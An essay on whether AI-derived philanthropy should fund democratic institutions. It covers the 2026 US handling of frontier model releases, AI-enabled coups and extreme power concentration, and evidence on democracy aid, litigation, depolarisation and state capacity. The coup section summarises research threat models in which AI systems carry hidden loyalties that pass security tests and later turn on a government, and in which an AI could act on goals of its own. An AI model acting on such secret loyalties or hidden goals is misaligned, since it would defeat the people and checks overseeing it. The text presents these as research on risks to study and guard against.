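A general version of the argument predates the AI fortunes. *Safeguarding liberal democracy*, an EA Forum reference page last edited in 2022, notes that liberal democracies seem to produce more peace, growth and innovation than other governments have, while totalitarian regimes killed an estimated 125 million people or more in the twentieth century. Weak institutions could also lead to disaster in two ways specific to AI, by producing bad AI policy and by making it easier for a few people to seize power with AI's help.

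### How working institutions might make AI safer

The policy route has several steps:

1. People outside the AI companies learn that a system is dangerous, through disclosure rules, reporters or employees who can speak up without ruining their careers.
2. A legislature writes rules that apply to every company and states publicly what a model has to pass.
3. An agency with expert staff tests the models and enforces the rules.
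4. Companies and members of the public can challenge the agency in court, which gives everyone a way to correct its mistakes.
5. The rules outlast the people who made them, so other countries can rely on them when they agree to limits of their own.

The last step has a well-known precedent in the history of government debt. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist who studies constitutional design, retells it. Before 1688 the English Crown often broke the terms of its loans, so lenders charged it high interest. After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change taxes or loan terms, and Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a monarch who cheated. This gave both sides reasons to keep the bargain, so lenders could trust it.

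A president who wants China to accept limits on AI must convince Chinese officials that the United States will keep its side of the deal after the next quarrel or election, much as a king who wants a loan must convince lenders that he will repay it. A statute enforced by inspectors and courts is more believable than one person's promise, though a new Congress can repeal it.

### Washington's improvised licensing system

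The Trump administration's treatment of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, is a good test of this route. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) has a detailed account, though it comes from a think tank that opposes the administration. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities. The government responded over the next few months:

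- On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced models. According to Al Habtoor Research Centre, it asked companies to give the government access to them for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the text denied authorizing any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".
- On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, its publicly available version. Brennan Center (2026) called the resulting ban on foreign users "chaotic". Anthropic had to withdraw both models, which came back on 1 July.
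- On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, which had asked for the limit. On 8 July the administration reportedly gave it permission for a wide release.
- In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary testing framework and declined to publish it. In November it was still refusing to release information about it.

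Critics with quite different politics have described these events the same way. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, calls the voluntary order de facto involuntary licensing. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* notes that the White House opposes AI regulation while shaping the industry by intervening company by company, with no clear rules. OpenAI went along with the request but, RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports, said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

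The law did little to prevent this. Just Security argued that the president couldn't lawfully create a licensing system without a statute to support it, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. But the administration never formally created one. It used existing export controls against one company, then made a request to another that had just seen this happen. Courts can strike down an order much more easily than they can reverse a company's decision to accept a request.

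It is less obvious that any of this made AI more dangerous. Secrecy probably makes mistakes harder to find, because independent scientists can't point out a missing test if they don't know what the tests are. A restriction that looks political also gives companies a reason to hide bad news. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February, and the administration has gone to court to defend labelling the company a "supply chain risk". In April, Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, and in June it had to withdraw the model. The quarrel may have had nothing to do with the withdrawal, but another company could easily conclude that it's safer to disclose less.

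The Center for American Progress also worries that secret rules could allow favouritism. In its two hypothetical examples, a president gives one party but not the other early access to a powerful model before an election, or holds up a company whose competitor his family has invested in.

The episode can also be read more favourably. The administration acted within about two months of Anthropic's announcement, even though Congress hadn't given the president explicit power over model releases. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate and that another president might have done something similar. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, though the article calls the resulting system "arbitrary, post-hoc". If Mythos was too dangerous to be available,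 a slower process with hearings and appeals would have left it online for longer.

The models came back after 19 days. The government may have fixed a real problem quickly or overreacted. Without published standards, outsiders can't tell which, so they can't learn much from the case.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It cites two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. Even with Democrats in control of Congress, any such law will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

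A donor could support this remedy without funding any democracy work, by paying experts to draft a good bill and persuade legislators to pass it. But the law would work only if Congress used its powers and the president obeyed the courts. V-Dem's score for checks by Congress fell sharply in 2025.

### Democracies also race, delay and give in to lobbying

Healthier institutions wouldn't guarantee safer AI. Donald Trump promised voters that he would repeal Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and he did so after winning the election. He also promised to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". Most people who voted for him probably did so for other reasons, but the election did nothing to slow the AI race.

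Democratic governments that restrain their own companies soon face pressure to stop. RANE warns that the restrictions of June 2026 could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies win foreign customers. China's rulers face less of this pressure at home. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that they can already veto any AI product their citizens might use. They could use this power to stop a dangerous model, but they also use it to censor what AI products tell people.

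Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, give a philosophical argument against assuming that democracy is the safest system. They start from a thought experiment by John Rawls, in which people choose the principles of a just society without knowing what place they will have in it. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political rights, including one vote each. Porter and Gibbons think these people would also worry a great deal about existential risk, since no generation would want earlier ones to have followed principles that endangered it. Their argument then goes roughly as follows:

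1. Most existential risks are complicated, individually unlikely and far off.
2. Nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to see which government handles it best. The only option is to compare how well different systems make informed, rational and long-term decisions in general.
3. Democracies have trouble with all of these. A single vote hardly ever changes a result, so voters have little reason to study the issues, and their friends may punish them for doubting their own side.
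4. Politicians who want to be re-elected prefer policies with benefits that voters will see soon. Many also depend on money from organisations with short-term interests, and powerful lobbies sometimes capture them.
5. It is therefore doubtful that democracy always minimizes existential risk, and people in Rawls's position have a reason to leave room for experiments with other systems.

Porter and Gibbons compare democracy to a racehorse with three legs in casts. A bettor would hesitate to back it in every race, even though the other horses might be in worse shape. They don't claim to know that democracy does worse than the alternatives, and they accept that today's democracies arguably perform better than today's autocracies. But they doubt that democratic institutions are the reason, and they think some untried system might outperform both.

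This is less useful to a donor than it seems. If American democracy fails, the likely replacement is a president with fewer checks on their power, rather than a carefully designed experiment. The point about short-sighted voters is also weaker if dangerous AI may arrive within a few years, as many risk-focused donors believe, because voters would live to see the consequences. But voters' ignorance and politicians' dependence on lobbies are still problems, and they suggest that donors should ask which parts of democracy reduce the danger.

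### Which parts of democracy reduce the danger

Barnes and Buhl (2021), in *Towards a longtermist framework for evaluating democracy-related interventions*, tried to answer this by dividing liberal democracy into seven features. They asked how each would affect seven goals that might improve the long-run future:

- preventing war between great powers;
- preventing authoritarianism;
- limiting the spread of dangerous information;
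- intellectual progress;
- economic growth;
- widening the circle of beings that people care about;
- building effective altruism.

They then guessed how much of each feature a society should ideally have, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Feature | Meaning | Ideal level | Main doubt about having more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive democracy | Free and fair elections, with results that take effect peacefully | 7 | Rule by experts might do better on war and growth |
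| Accuracy | Voters get the representatives they prefer | 8 | Less accurate voting systems may have other benefits, such as stability |
| Responsiveness | Policy follows voters' preferences | 6 | Voters may want harmful policies |
| Participation | People vote and take part in other ways | 8 | None given |
| Voter competence | Voters are well informed and decide well | 10 | Hard to think of any |
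| Liberalism | The rule of law and individual rights limit the government | 8 | Dangerous information spreads more easily, and dangerous people are harder to catch |
| Inclusion | Nearly everyone has rights, and everyone's interests count | 9 | Depends on who or what a society includes |

The scores are ideal levels, so they don't show which features should get the most money. A society might already score 8 on one feature and 3 on another.

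The framework is more useful for comparing projects. Barnes and Buhl imagine a donor who can fund either a campaign for voting reform or a group that promotes human rights and a free press. Voting reform mainly improves accuracy, which may reduce the risks of war and authoritarianism. The human rights group mainly strengthens liberalism, which may reduce the same risks and have several other benefits, but could also help dangerous information spread. Barnes and Buhl don't take the next step of estimating how large each effect is.

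They are especially confident that liberalism helps prevent authoritarianism. For a donor worried about AI, this favours work on courts, legislative oversight and the press over efforts to raise turnout or make policy follow opinion polls more closely. The objection about dangerous information doesn't seem strong enough to change this, because governments can forbid people to publish the genetic code of a lethal virus without weakening free speech in general.

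Barnes and Buhl describe the framework as a three-week starter project from an internship, and they thought they had probably got some things wrong. It is also odd, for anyone outside the movement, to judge democracy by whether it helps effective altruism grow. Overall, Barnes and Buhl concluded cautiously that work on liberal democracy seemed "not very neglected" and that its effects on the seven goals often seemed small, unclear or mixed. They wrote this in 2021, before the recent decline of American democracy and before most people in the field expected powerful AI so soon.

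### How AI could help someone seize power

The second route doesn't depend on bad policy. It begins when AI replaces the soldiers and officials who could otherwise refuse a ruler's orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that a very small group, perhaps even one person, could then take over an established democracy. They describe three ways it could happen:

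- A head of state or military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that person and nobody else. No one is left who might refuse an illegal order.
- The head of an AI project builds secret loyalties into its systems. Military robots could pass every security test and still turn on the government years later. Earlier systems could also pass the loyalty on to the ones they help to build.
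- A few insiders keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and break into computers until nobody can stop them.

A plot is more likely to survive if it needs fewer people. In an invented example, a plot needs 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of refusing loudly enough to ruin it. If they decide independently, the plot has a 0.004% chance of surviving. With only 20 people, its chance is 82%. Real people don't decide independently. Soldiers watch one another to see who will obey, so a coup can succeed or collapse in a few hours. But AI systems trained in the same way might not hesitate at all.

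In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson discussed how such a coup might happen. Someone could subvert the existing armed forces, or a private group could build its own AI-controlled force. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The last possibility is closest to what critics of AI philanthropy fear, because it begins with ordinary democratic backsliding. A president who has already filled the security services with loyalists and intimidated the press would find it much easier to put loyal machines in place.

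*Extreme power concentration*, a profile from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, adds that a country or company with a big enough lead in cyberattacks might take control of another country's military systems or disable them. It also points out that coup plotters have sometimes needed only a few battalions because they persuaded the rest of the army not to intervene.

There are reasons to doubt that any of this will happen soon. Armies will probably be careful about weapons that could be turned against their own government, although war or an arms race might make them less so. No company can keep the best AI to itself if several competitors are only weeks or months behind. Someone planning a coup would also have to trust the AI, which might act against the plotters too if it had goals of its own.

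### Losing power without a coup

Later work is about how most people could lose their influence without anyone breaking the law. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 it automates AI research, and the American government, afraid of China, merges all AI development under a secret council where Apex holds three of nine seats. By 2032 AI companies pay most of the government's taxes. When the president tries to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models, which run on Apex's systems, predict disaster, and the president gives up. By 2035 Apex and the company it merged with effectively decide what the council knows and does, even though elections could continue throughout.

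In this story, the government no longer depends on ordinary people for money. Governments today want healthy, educated citizens partly because such people work harder and pay more tax. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, politicians would still need votes but would have less reason to care about anything else voters could offer or withhold. People might also rely on AI advisers biased towards the companies that made them. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* makes the related point that a government might depend so heavily on one company's chips or models that the company could dictate terms to it.

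Such an arrangement could last much longer than past dictatorships. Workers couldn't force change by striking if nobody needed their labor. An AI government could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator died. And a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies to bring it down. For these reasons, many longtermists class extreme concentration of power as an existential risk, although most democracies that failed in the past later regained their freedom.

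Concentrated power could reduce some other dangers. If only one project were building advanced AI, it would have no competitors and could spend more time on safety. Fewer people would also have access to systems that can design biological weapons. 80,000 Hours takes this argument seriously but thinks regulation, international agreements and technical work could reduce the same dangers without giving a few people so much power. The race to become the sole winner could itself be very dangerous.

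### Who would enforce the safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to set and enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. 80,000 Hours also recommends training AI to follow the law, protecting whistleblowers, and giving Congress and outside auditors access to capabilities too dangerous to release.

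These measures can work against each other. More government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power, but it can make it easier for government officials to do so. The licensing episode of 2026 shows how this might happen. A president who can hold back any new model can stop a dangerous one, but can also demand favours from the company that built it. The James Madison Institute worries that concessions could start out in the public interest and later be used to restrict free speech.

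Democracies usually deal with concentrated power by dividing it. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress approve the government's most important AI systems. The Senate confirms senior officials but not ordinary employees, which makes sense because one dishonest clerk can do only limited damage. But a single AI system could eventually do the work of whole bureaucracies, and LawAI argues that such a system deserves at least some of the scrutiny a senior official gets.

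Companies have similar problems with their own rules. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. *The Enlightened Absolutists* credits the company for this but objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the principles and can change them at any time. The essay compares this to the rule of Frederick the Great of Prussia, an enlightened king whose successors didn't have to share his values. As a first step, it suggests an outside board of five to seven people with access to safety tests and internal discussions, and perhaps the power to delay a release by 90 days.

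Nearly all of these safeguards depend on working institutions. If an auditor finds that a military system is secretly loyal to the president, somebody has to be willing and able to act on the finding against the president's wishes. An outside board can hold a company to its contract only if courts will enforce it. So the instrumental case is strongest for the institutions that would have to respond to a warning about AI, especially congressional committees, courts, inspectors and investigative reporters. It's much weaker for the many other democracy projects.

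### Whether donors have only renamed the cause

Many people who focus on existential risk already treat concentration of power as one of the main dangers from AI. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists it beside catastrophic misuse and loss of control. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI, gives "Democratize institutions" as one of three remedies. Another is to protect the world against AI disasters, partly because fear of them makes people want to centralize power. If that's right, some ordinary biosecurity or cybersecurity work also protects democracy.

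In 2022, 80,000 Hours rated safeguarding liberal democracy as a potential top priority, according to the EA Forum page. Forethought reports that 80,000 Hours has since ranked extreme power concentration second among the world's problems. The fear of dictatorship now ranks higher, but the problem is defined more narrowly around AI.

A guide for major donors has the same emphasis. According to Longterm Wiki, *The Foundation Layer*, by Tyler John of the Effective Institutions Project, argues that within a few years AI may be able to do everything people can do. It warns of three threats to civilization: loss of control over AI, dangerous new technologies such as novel bioweapons, and "the radical concentration of power". Avoiding such concentration is one of the five areas it proposes for grants.

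The guide also says that AI is arriving under "weak institutions with limited technological expertise". But the Effective Institutions Project, which runs a fund based on the guide, lists these ways to avoid concentration of power:

- audits of AI models;
- AI tools that help people coordinate;
- human oversight of advanced AI;
- economic mechanism design, which means designing rules and incentives for an economy with powerful AI.

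None of these would directly strengthen a court, a newspaper or an election office. John's guide describes the solutions as mostly clear and tractable, while 80,000 Hours thinks so few people have tried anything that it's hard to know what works.

Many donors evidently think this problem is important, but they have funded little work on it so far. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant programme for it, worth $4 million, and a few dozen people working on it. The $4 million was about 3% of what Coefficient's technical AI safety team gave out that year, though private funding was also available, according to 80,000 Hours. *Extreme power concentration*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, names just three groups focused on the problem, including the author's own.

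One way to tell whether a grant is also democracy work is to ask whether it would still be useful if AI progress stopped. A test for secret loyalties in AI models would no longer be useful. Expert staff for a congressional committee and lawyers who defend federal whistleblowers would still help Congress oversee the government. A lawsuit to make the administration publish its testing framework falls in between, because it would mainly improve AI policy but might also limit official secrecy in general.

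By this test, most of the work these donors favour is AI governance or technical research. Permanent dictatorship fits the definition of existential risk they have used for years, so they can honestly call it one. But a donor who pays only for model audits hasn't answered the complaint that Smith put to Alexander Berger about Coefficient and American democracy. That complaint was about institutions under strain now, and the audits may depend on those institutions surviving.

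### How strong the connection would have to be

The instrumental case depends on how much weak institutions raise the risk from AI and how much a gift can strengthen them. There are no good estimates of that increase in risk, but an invented example shows how large it would have to be for the case to hold.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% if American institutions stay sound and 7% if they fail. A gift that made failure one percentage point less likely would then cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.02 points. If Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion budget for AI safety and governance cut that chance by 0.1 points by itself, a 0.02-point cut would cost $2 billion at the same rate. The gift to protect institutions would be the better way to prevent catastrophe only if it cost less than that. If failing institutions raised the risk by only 0.2 points, the limit would be $200 million.

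Donors who also value democracy for its own sake could reasonably give more than that. Those who care only about preventing catastrophe would need evidence that a gift of this size can change how a country's institutions fare, because American foundations already spend around $3 billion a year trying to do this.

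## What donations to democratic institutions achieve

Donors can get a reasonable estimate of how many deaths a gift to a malaria charity will prevent, but no such estimate exists for a gift to a newspaper or a legal defence fund. Researchers have measured some effects of democracy work, though, and the results vary widely depending on what donors are trying to change.

| What the money acts on | How it could help | Where it can fail |
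|---|---|---|
| Immediate threats | Lawyers block an unlawful order; observers deter intimidation at polling places | The government ignores the ruling; someone else would have paid for the case |
| Civil society and news | Groups and reporters expose abuses, and voters or officials punish them | Few people notice, or those who do have no power to act |
| Public attitudes | People stop supporting politicians who break democratic rules | The change fades, or doesn't affect how anyone votes |
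| Electoral rules | New rules reward candidates with broader appeal, who govern with more restraint | Voters reject the reform, or parties learn to get around it |
| State capacity | Public services improve, and people become readier to defend the system | Agencies don't change; trust doesn't follow; a bad government uses the new capacity |

### What foreign aid has bought

Most of the evidence on what funding for democratic institutions achieves across whole countries comes from foreign aid, because the United States has given countries very different amounts for decades. Democracy aid pays for several things at once, including courts, election offices, civil society groups and news media.

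In *The Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2003*, Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and Seligson (2007) used USAID's budget records to separate democracy aid from other aid. They then estimated the path each country would probably have followed anyway, given factors such as its wealth, ethnic divisions and past experience of democracy. Countries did better than estimated when they received more democracy aid. An extra $10 million was associated with a gain of about a quarter of a point on a 13-point scale of political freedom. Aid for other purposes made no measurable difference.

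A quarter of a point is large compared with the 0.04 points the average country was gaining each year. But the average country received only $2.3 million of this aid a year, enough for a gain of about 0.06 points.

The figures would be misleading if American officials sent more money to countries that were about to become democratic. Finkel and colleagues checked for this in several ways, such as comparing each country only with itself at other times, and the effect stayed about the same size.

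Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they repeated the work for USAID with newer data. Their report, *Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building* (2018), covered 145 countries and used V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, on a scale of 0 to 100. In 1992–2000, $10 million bought about 7 points, but in 2001–14 it bought only about 0.3. Some of the drop may be due to the spending figures for the two periods coming partly from different databases. Still, in an academic version of the work, *Effects of US Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2014* (2020), the researchers write that the effect "decreased dramatically". The 1990s were probably an unusually good time to fund democracy, since communist governments had just fallen and many of their successors wanted the help.

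The later effect is small relative to V-Dem's definition of a democratic recovery, which requires a rise of at least 10 points on the same scale. At 0.3 points for every $10 million, a rise that large would take more than $330 million a year in a single country. Extra aid would probably stop helping before then, because its effect approaches zero once a country receives $200–300 million a year.

Other researchers also tend to find that democracy aid helps a little. In *Does aid support democracy?*, Gisselquist, Niño-Zarazúa and Samarin (2021) reviewed 91 quantitative studies of aid of all kinds, chosen from 145,861 search results. Of these, 60 found that aid was associated with more democracy, 39 that it was associated with less, and 17 found no effect. The numbers add up to more than 91 because some studies had mixed results, such as that aid helped in democracies and did harm in autocracies.

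The results are better for democracy aid alone than for general development aid. Gisselquist (2022) counts 32 studies of democracy aid, of which 26 found a positive effect, nine a negative one and five none. For general development aid, 39 found a positive effect, 30 a negative one and 13 none.

Counting studies shows the direction of the evidence but not the size of the effect, and it gives careless and careful studies equal weight. Only 46 of the 91 studies used instrumental variables, the usual statistical method for checking that aid leads to democracy and not the other way round. Gisselquist and colleagues also left out field experiments on single projects because results from one place may not apply elsewhere. That's sensible when comparing countries, but those experiments are often the best evidence a donor can get about a particular kind of grant.

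The same group then ran their own analysis of 148 countries from 1995 to 2018. *Aid's impact on democracy* (Niño-Zarazúa, Horigoshi and Gisselquist, 2022) found that aid had a small positive effect, which was stronger for aid to civil society, free media and human rights. It also found that aid was better at supporting countries already becoming more democratic than at stopping democratic decline.

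### Applying this to the United States

That last finding is awkward for critics of AI philanthropy, whose case for giving now depends on the decline of American democracy. Finkel and colleagues found something similar. In their data, aid did more when:

- the country had received little democracy aid before;
- funding was steady from year to year;
- the money went to one or two kinds of work;
- the country received little American security aid;
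- the country was neither very democratic nor very autocratic;
- its democracy wasn't already declining sharply.

Democracy in the United States is declining sharply, and American foundations already spend around $3 billion a year on it. If these results applied there, an extra dollar would do little.

These studies' findings may not carry over well to American foundations working at home. The foundations know their own country better than USAID knew most of the places it worked in, and nobody can dismiss them as foreign agents. A grant's effect is also harder to detect when it stops a decline than when it produces a rise, because the country's score stays where it was. Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues acknowledge that a steady score can be a success. Still, a donor needs a reason to think democracy work is more effective in a rich country whose democracy is declining than these studies found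 it to be elsewhere.

The aid studies also offer a rare test of whether neglected causes give better returns. In a country with no earlier democracy aid, $10 million produced a gain of about half a point. The same amount produced a third of a point where aid had averaged $100 million a year for five years, and a quarter of a point where it had averaged $200 million. Doubling previous funding from $100 million to $200 million therefore reduced the value of the next gift by about a quarter. If each 10% increase in funding solved the same share of a problem, the value would have fallen by half. Neglect mattered in these countries, but less than the usual reasoning about neglected causes suggests, at least until spending got very high.

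This gives some support to funding groups abroad that lost American money in 2025, especially in countries that never had much of it. But the finding about steady funding counts against making a large grant and leaving two years later, which would put many of those groups through a second sudden loss of funding.

### Lawsuits and election protection

Work on immediate threats produces its results more directly than most democracy work does. If a court blocks an order that would have removed thousands of people from the voter rolls, the benefit is clear and quick. But it is hard to know whether a new donor's money led to the ruling.

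Power for Democracies, which evaluates pro-democracy groups for donors, found reasonable evidence for strategic litigation, meaning lawsuits that aim to change how a law works for everyone. But when it looked for ways to protect the 2026 midterms, it dropped litigation early on because well-funded organisations already dominated the field. It judged that a few million dollars more were unlikely to make a difference that year. Extra donations can achieve little even where lawsuits are valuable on average. The evaluator may have missed gaps that opened when large law firms stopped taking cases against the administration, and it thinks litigation deserves another look before 2028.

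The evaluator recommended sending volunteers, lawyers and independent observers to contested districts instead, and all five experts it interviewed supported this. The best evidence was a large field experiment in Colombia, where a citizen observation programme led people to report more irregularities. Campaigns that knew about the programme also seemed to manipulate votes less. In Nigeria, a nationwide randomized trial found that community campaigns against political violence reduced the violence and raised turnout, even among people the campaigns hadn't reached directly. In the United States, a survey experiment with 10,000 people found that they trusted elections more when officials explained the security measures in advance.

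None of these studies tested what worried the experts most, immigration agents or soldiers near polling places. An observer who can embarrass a local party boss may have no effect on a federal agent. A smooth election wouldn't show whether observers had deterred interference, because nobody may have planned any.

### Changing what voters think

Public attitudes are the easiest part of the field to study, since researchers can show people a video and ask them questions afterwards. Academics and activists submitted 252 ideas for improving them to a contest called the Strengthening Democracy Challenge. In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) tested the 25 most promising on 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans. They randomly assigned each person to a treatment or a control group, then measured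 three main attitudes on scales of 0 to 100.

| Attitude | Average without treatment | Treatments that reduced it | Largest reduction | Share of the effect left after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the other party | 68.1 | 23 of 25 | 10.5 points | 32% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 6 of 25 | 5.8 points | 7% |
| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | 5 of 25 | 2.8 points | 53% |

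The results were good at first. One of the best treatments for reducing dislike of the other party was a video of British people getting on well despite their political disagreements. The best one for reducing support for undemocratic practices was telling people that they had overestimated how many voters in the other party supported such practices.

Making people friendlier to the other party didn't reliably reduce their support for undemocratic practices. A message telling Democrats and Republicans that they all belonged to an "exhausted majority" lowered dislike of the other party by about 10 points but slightly raised support for undemocratic practices. Another message was a video about countries where democracy had collapsed, ending with the 2021 attack on the Capitol. It cut support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but raised support for partisan violence by 2.3 points, mostly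 among the most conservative Republicans. A donor who measured only the attitude that improved would have missed the harm.

The effects also faded quickly. If the best treatment against undemocratic practices lost as much as the others did, its 5.8 points would have shrunk to 0.4 within two weeks. Voelkel and colleagues wanted to find out which kinds of message work, so that others could use them in schools, in campaigns or on social media. They did not expect one online session to change people permanently.

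A later study, *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), combines 77 treatments from 25 earlier studies with two large new experiments. The average treatment reduced dislike of the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect decayed within two weeks. Giving people several treatments at once, or repeating treatment later, didn't make the reduction much larger or longer-lasting. The researchers concluded that donors and reformers should look beyond individual voters to how political leaders behave and what the political system rewards.

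### Changing the rules of elections

That conclusion supports the case for changing electoral rules, though it doesn't prove that such reforms work. Changing a rule is attractive because the effects can last for decades after one successful campaign, while a change in attitudes may not last until the next election. But reformers can spend heavily and get nothing. In November 2024, voters in Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon rejected plans for ranked-choice voting, which lets people rank candidates in order of preference.

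Even a successful reform campaign protects democracy only if the reform changes who gets elected or how they behave, and parties have a strong incentive to adapt. Power for Democracies found reasonable evidence for campaigns to reform laws and courts, but that evidence covers a wide range of countries and reforms. A donor would need much more specific evidence before funding a change to one state's primaries.

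### Improving government itself

The Recoding America Fund tries to improve state capacity. Jennifer Pahlka, who worked on government technology in the Obama White House, helped start it in October 2025 and named it after her book. Statecraft (2025), a newsletter whose author sits on the fund's board, describes a plan to spend $120 million over six years. FedScoop's *In the age of DOGE, new venture aims war chest at government efficacy* reports that the $120 million was a target and that the fund still had "significant fundraising" to do. The fund's early backers include Arnold Ventures and the Packard Foundation.

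The fund wants governments to hire and keep good people, give them the right work, buy or build technology that suits the job, and test plans on a small scale before committing to them. Its staff include former aides to both parties. It plans to work with states as well as the federal government, mostly by making grants to other organisations.

Pahlka explained the reasoning in the ChinaTalk interview *State Capacity for the AI Era*. People expect dealing with the government to be as easy as dealing with companies, and she thinks it is bad for democracy when it isn't. AI has made the gap between government and companies much wider. Her favourite example is New Jersey's unemployment insurance, which has 7,119 pages of regulations. A programme like that can't cope when a crisis brings in 10 or 20 times the usual number of claims.

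One could argue from this that AI fortunes should be spent on government. AI made the donors rich and is widening the gap, but it could also help to close it. The fund's whole budget is $20 million a year, which is tiny compared with what the new fortunes could provide. Better government could also help with AI itself, since an agency can't test frontier models if it can't hire people who understand them.

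Pahlka admits that politics is the weak point. AI can shorten 7,119 pages of rules, but it can't get a legislature to pass the new version. Almost every bad rule benefits somebody, and she no longer believes that showing how foolish a rule is will be enough to remove it. North Carolina's legislature has asked for a complete overhaul of its civil service system, and the fund has paid for fellows to help. That's promising, but it doesn't show that grants can produce reform where legislators haven't already asked for it.

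Michael Leahy, formerly Maryland's chief information officer, welcomed the fund but told FedScoop that he wanted to hear more about the problems it would tackle. The fund had only just launched, so the criticism was early, but donors should still ask for such specifics. The wait for unemployment benefits, for example, is easy to measure, and the fund could report it before and after its grants.

Shorter waits may not make people defend courts and elections. Many people might enjoy better services and still vote for a candidate who ignores judges. Civil service reform can also weaken a check on power, because rules that make it easier to dismiss bad employees also make it easier to dismiss honest ones. Pahlka warns that reform must not lead to mass turnover with every new administration and "a culture of fear". For a donor who cares mainly about democracy, state capacity is fairly easy to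 measure but only indirectly related to what they want to protect.

### Choosing democracy grants by evidence

Several organisations have tried to pick democracy grants the way GiveWell picks health charities. In January 2024, German journalists exposed a secret far-right meeting, and more than 2 million people joined protests in defence of democracy. Effektiv Spenden, a German platform that recommends effective charities, responded with a fund called Defending Democracy.

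Effektiv Spenden acknowledged that the evidence was weak. It called its recommendations speculative, labelled the fund a "beta", and asked existing donors to give only money they weren't already planning to give elsewhere. It thought the fund could still improve the choices of people who were going to support democracy anyway. That goal is modest, and much easier to achieve than showing that democracy grants do as much good as malaria nets.

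A commenter on an effective altruism forum objected that Effektiv Spenden had a conflict of interest. Effektiv Spenden had helped launch Power for Democracies, yet it listed the democracy fund alongside charities that independent evaluators had vetted, with only a small label to distinguish it. The objection doesn't show that any grant was bad, but donors had reason to want a clearer separation. According to Effektiv Spenden's *Major update on our Defending Democracy Fund* (2025), the fund's beta phase ended in July 2025, and it began to make grants worldwide, guided by Power for Democracies. Power for Democracies' first research results weren't due until November.

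Power for Democracies took nine months to produce its first recommendations:

1. Researchers chose seven countries by asking how important each was, how serious the threat was, and whether civil society could still do anything about it.
2. They quickly reviewed the evidence for about 35 tactics, from investigative journalism to lobbying against corruption.
3. They studied each country in depth, with about five expert interviews in each, and worked out how the best tactics might succeed there.
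4. Two researchers scored each promising organisation separately, and the team spoke to its earlier funders.

The first recommendations from this process were for groups in Argentina and Turkey that do strategic litigation and legal support. The team had also chosen Hungary, but largely stopped work there when proposed legislation threatened to restrict foreign funding. Hungarians then voted Viktor Orbán out in April 2026. A nine-month process will often be too slow to keep up with political events, though the research director argues that groups cope better with a crisis if they had steady funding beforehand.

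The research director said "not much with precision" when asked how much is known about what works. Most studies are historical cases or small experiments that measure attitudes for a short time. The director thinks the evaluator adds most value by comparing organisations, because some have much better plans, contacts and leaders than others. That's plausible, but nobody has yet compared the evaluator's picks with those of an experienced donor who didn't use its research.

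One reader asked why Power for Democracies recommended Freedom2Vote, which tries to raise turnout, when some of Donald Trump's strongest supporters seldom vote. If so, higher turnout might help the politicians the donor fears. Another reader criticized the midterm project for combining filters that sounded reasonable but didn't produce a reliable ranking. One filter, for example, was whether a threat had occurred in the United States in the past 30 years, although the worst threats to democracy may be new. Power for Democracies did look at other countries where American evidence was missing. It was also open about having done the evidence review in under a month, with a good deal of help from Claude, and about accepting any tactic that had even one credible example of success.

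Focus for Democracy avoids most of this uncertainty by estimating only how many votes a campaign programme produces for every $1,000, using randomized trials where it can. It often gets the raw data from the groups it is assessing and does the calculations itself. Its standard, set out in *Our Approach*, is more votes per dollar in important close races than any known alternative. Those include races for president and governor, and for less prominent offices that matter to the rule of law, such as state supreme court seats.

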